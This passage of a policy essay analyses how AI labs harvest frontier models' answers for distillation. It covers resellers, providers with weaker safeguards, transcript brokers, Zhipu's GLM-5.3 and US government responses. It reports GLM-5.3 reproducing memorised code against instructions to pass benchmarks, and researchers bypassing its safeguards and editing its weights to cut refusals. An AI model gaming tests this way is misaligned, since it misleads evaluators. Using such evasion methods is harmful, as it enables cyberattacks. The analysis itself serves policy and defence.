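OpenAI's current criteria leave room for judgment because, besides identity and risk, they consider an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is hard to measure objectively. Its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed explanation would help fraudulent applicants, but it also makes a mistaken or unfair decision very difficult to challenge.

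Government control might be no fairer or more precise. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government later lifted the restrictions.

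While the order was in force, Anthropic could not serve anyone without knowing their nationality, but the order wasn't a general law requiring AI companies to verify their customers. Anthropic now gives legal compliance as one reason for its identity checks, though its help page doesn't name a law that requires them. A general duty to verify customers would stop a careful provider from losing business to one that doesn't check identity. It would also make every customer hand over documents, including the great majority who never ask about viruses or exploits. A duty limited to the most permissive tiers would avoid most of that burden and cover the models from which a single verified account can collect the most dual-use data.

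## Resellers and providers with weaker safeguards

A harvester that one provider turns away can try another. Several companies sell models that write good code and explain software flaws, and some resellers offer more than one company's models.

### What it costs to switch

What a harvester pays for each usable answer is roughly

cost per usable answer = cost per request ÷ (share answered × share useful)

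The cost per request includes the price of replacing banned accounts. As an invented example, suppose a request costs 10 cents at each of two providers and half of the answers are usable for training. The first provider's model answers 80% of the harvester's cyber requests, so each usable answer costs 25 cents. The second provider's model answers 50%, which raises the cost to 40 cents.

If the first provider improves its filters until they let through only 2%, a usable answer from its model will cost $10, 40 times as much as before. The harvester will instead move to the second provider and pay 40 cents, only 60% more than it used to pay.

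Switching providers can still set a harvester back, because the second model may produce worse training data and the harvester may need new accounts and new software. The first provider's filters set the harvester back only as much as switching does, which depends mostly on the competitor's model and safeguards.

### How Zhipu chose its teacher

The best-documented example is Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai. Before it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, its researchers used public datasets of known vulnerabilities to build capture-the-flag challenges, in which a solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These challenges suit harvesting because the retrieved text shows that a solution worked, so researchers can discard failed attempts without reading them.

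Zhipu wanted a frontier model's solutions to the challenges and first tried to get them from Anthropic's Fable. Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up on it. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's leading model, specifically because they judged both models' safeguards to be weaker. The other laboratory's model solved the challenges, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded its answers.

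This is only Anthropic's account, and it makes Fable look good. Anthropic doesn't name the other laboratory or say how many solutions Zhipu collected. But the account is also awkward for Anthropic, because one of the two weaker models was its own Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Better filters on Fable did nothing to protect that model. The operator of the biology platform similarly sent other companies' models requests that Claude would refuse.

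Fable's safeguards also protected only some of its capabilities. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA accuses Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5. Moonshot sought skills such as coding, data analysis and agentic reasoning, which Fable provides to any paying customer.

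### What the tests of GLM-5.3 can show

In an assessment published on 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) released so far. CAISI put it about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of cyber benchmarks (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

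Anthropic's own tests gave broadly similar results. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

These results show that Zhipu's model improved a great deal at hacking in about two months, but not how much of the improvement came from harvested solutions. Zhipu also trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such practice can improve a model without any teacher, or it can build on a teacher's examples, as it did in Javaheri and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

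To separate the two effects, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the harvested solutions and once without. Only Zhipu has the data to do that. Until it does, CAISI's findings are compatible with harvested data having contributed most of the improvement or very little.

The tests make Opus 4.6 an unlikely source of the new skill. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was already about as capable as Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks, so training GLM-5.2's successor on Opus 4.6's solutions would have added little. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that Zhipu used Opus 4.6 mainly as a grader. If harvested solutions made a large difference, they probably came from the unnamed laboratory's model.

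In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry had similarly suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this. Anthropic later reported that Zhipu had extracted reasoning from Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June and the activity Anthropic counted continued into July, so at least some of that material came too late to train the model.

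The benchmark scores may also overstate what GLM-5.3 can do with unfamiliar software. The security research firm Irregular found that the model kept reproducing code from memory after being told not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful vulnerability-finding runs Irregular examined. But memory cannot fully explain the model's success, because Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into a working exploit.

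Irregular also ran simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, compared with nine of ten for GPT-6 Astra in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks.

Zhipu had tried to prevent such use. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor its actions.

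Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3's safeguards for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against the safeguarded Claude models. The researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights to make it refuse less, which cut its refusal rate from above 90% to about 3% on one set of harmful requests and 2% on another. The altered model kept most of its general scientific ability.

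Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making open weights look dangerous, though Irregular's finding about refusals supports the same conclusion. In another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. A novice who had never harvested training data could afford that, though Anthropic's researcher presumably knew better than a novice what to ask for.

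### Transcripts for sale

A laboratory can also train on Claude's answers without querying Claude itself. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had bought them from intermediaries that saved their users' exchanges with Claude. These intermediaries included third-party applications and routing services that pass each request to one of several models.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose its relationship to MiniMax. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created the service to harvest exchanges for training.

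The suspicion is reasonable, but the choice of models is weak evidence for it. Customers in China can get Chinese models directly, so a reseller interested only in profit might also sell just American ones. It is more suspicious that an AI developer would secretly resell its competitors' models. A record of MiniMax training on the service's logs would settle the question, but Anthropic has not published one.

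Checking why people use a model will not catch this trade in saved exchanges, because the original users have ordinary reasons for their questions. For example, a reseller might pass a programmer's question about a bug to Claude, keep a copy of the exchange and sell it to a broker a month later. The reseller may not have decided to sell it when Claude answered, so there may have been no harvesting plan to discover.

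Some people whose conversations were relayed shared working credentials, which they probably would not have done if they had expected a foreign AI company to receive them. DeepSeek's relay to Claude carried requests from an IT operator who was working with data from a Russian government agency, including live credentials for a government database. An engineer revealed internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies through Moonshot's relay.

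A modest reseller with 10,000 users who each have 20 exchanges a day with Claude could save 6 million exchanges in 30 days. If one in 1,000 concerned a particular specialist subject, the collection would contain 6,000 on that subject, six times the number that Kaunismaa and colleagues estimated was enough for a significant gain in chemistry. The reseller could sell the same collection to five laboratories, although the provider served each answer only once. Banning the reseller's accounts would stop the collection from growing but would not affect the copies already sold.

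Bought transcripts lack the model's full reasoning, and the buyer cannot choose the questions. A group that wants help with one unusual virus may find that no customer ever asked about it. This is much less of a problem for a laboratory that wants general coding ability, because ordinary users ask about programming every day.

Providers can look for unauthorised resale instead of malicious intent. An account that relays requests from many unrelated people without permission breaks the rules whether or not its operator sells the logs. But many applications have the provider's permission to relay requests from thousands of people. To find out whether one of them sells its logs, a provider would need a contract that forbids the sale and some right to inspect how the company stores and uses them. An inspection could still miss a copy that an employee made.

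### Sharing between companies

A campaign that uses several providers looks smaller to each of them. A harvester that wants 1,000 answers can take 250 from each of four companies, none of which sees enough traffic to recognise a campaign of that size. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the American agencies say Chinese companies deliberately spread their operations across providers and platforms for this reason. Their routes include the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms and aggregators that automatically obscure information about the user.

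Anthropic shares what it learns about abusive networks with other laboratories, cloud platforms and government authorities. Another company can use a list of suspicious network addresses or payment details to look for accounts that belong to the same operator. But sharing this information also spreads mistakes. Suppose a legitimate business uses five providers, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging it. If all five ban any customer that one of them flags, the business has an almost 0.5% chance of losing all five accounts. If they ban only customers that at least two of them flag, the chance falls to about 0.001%.

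In practice the providers' mistakes would overlap, because a research team's benchmark run could look suspicious to all five for the same reason. Companies that share their suspicions would therefore also need to share their reasons, and a customer cleared by one provider would need a way to tell the others.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 brief was a first step towards cooperation. It describes common harvesting methods and the capabilities that harvesters target, and its stated purpose is to help develop shared norms and inform effective safeguards. A common vocabulary is useful because investigators at different companies can otherwise describe the same technique in different terms. But the brief sets no minimum level of protection and does not describe how members should exchange information, so a company could agree with all of it without changing its practices.

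### What Washington has proposed

According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, Michael Kratsios wrote in the White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 that the administration would give American AI companies intelligence about harvesting campaigns, including the tactics involved, and help them develop defences. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that the administration also planned to make it easier for companies to coordinate and to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

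Kratsios also argued that laboratories which build on harvested data have "fragile foundations" and should have little confidence in their own models. GLM-5.3 complicates this argument. Zhipu relied on other companies' models for part of its training material, and Irregular caught GLM-5.3 breaking rules, but the model still built working exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview. If better defences cut off Zhipu's supply of this material, it might make slower progress on its next model, but the one it has already released would keep working.

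In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. Their advisory makes three recommendations to American developers:

- They should detect and counter harvesting comprehensively.
- They should make targeted changes to how their models respond.
- They should share intelligence with other organisations.

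The agencies also called for the government, private industry and allied countries to share information. This would help most against operators that use several companies at once. It would do little about a legitimate application that sells its logs, because its accounts would show no sign of a campaign. The advisory also lets companies decide how much to spend on following it, and a provider that does less than its competitors may gain customers who dislike strict filters.

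Penalties, which Anthropic asked Congress for in its June letter about Alibaba, might give harvesters a stronger reason to stop. They could deter a company that sells in the United States or depends on American chips, but the government would have to establish who did the harvesting. That would be difficult when a laboratory bought its transcripts from a broker, who bought them from a reseller with stolen accounts. Penalties also can't recover the data or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

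The Chinese embassy called the April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. CyberScoop reports that American agencies believe China's leaders tacitly encourage the harvesting without directing it.

Zhipu did not respond when Axios asked about Graphistry's suspicion in June. When it launched GLM-5.3, it defended wide access to such models, arguing that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not just the few organisations that closed-model companies select. This is a fair criticism of programmes like Daybreak Red, which independent researchers can't join, but it is not a response to the accusation of harvesting.

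### What a minimum standard would have to cover

If all the major providers met a common minimum standard, a harvester would gain less by switching between them. The standard would have to cover every model that can still teach something dangerous, whatever its age. Companies concentrate their strongest safeguards on their newest models, which makes sense when the danger comes from a single answer. But Zhipu found a use for an older model, and Kaunismaa and colleagues' student models learned dangerous chemistry from a model released in 2024. A provider could add newer filters to its old models or withdraw them from sale, though withdrawal would disrupt customers whose software depends on them.

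The standard would also have to apply wherever customers can buy access, because a filter on a provider's own API achieves little if a cloud platform sells the same model without it. Aggregators would have to pass on enough information for the provider to tell one customer from another, and resellers would have to promise not to sell transcripts. Monitoring would have to cover customers with zero-data-retention contracts without breaking those terms.

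It would be better to define the standard by results than by a list of safeguards, because two companies can both have output classifiers that block very different things. An independent tester could measure how much it costs to get a usable answer on a sensitive subject from each provider, and how many legitimate requests each one refuses. Without the second measurement, a provider could meet the standard by refusing every question about biology.

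Even a standard that every closed provider met would become less effective as open-weight models caught up. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, which put it four to seven months behind the frontier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, compared with CAISI's estimate of four. The two estimates are based on different tests, so the difference does not mean that either is wrong.

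For most harvesters, the practical gap is smaller still. CAISI's comparison included some American models available only to vetted users. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. A harvester with an ordinary account can't use those restricted models or switch off the safeguards. For writing exploits, it may already learn more from GLM-5.3, which answers freely, than from a better closed model that blocks the question.

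On these estimates, safeguards on a closed model's cyber answers give defenders roughly four to seven months before an open model can produce answers of similar quality. Software companies can use that time to find and repair flaws, as Anthropic's partners did when they found more than 10,000 with Mythos Preview. Afterwards, an attacker can train another model on the open model's answers or use the open model directly. These estimates cover only cybersecurity, and the gap in biology may be quite different.

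A standard agreed among American companies would not bind Zhipu. Anthropic wants governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including open-weight ones, and developers to add safeguards to models with advanced cyber skills. For an open-weight model, the testing has to happen before release, because the developer can't take the weights back if the results are bad.
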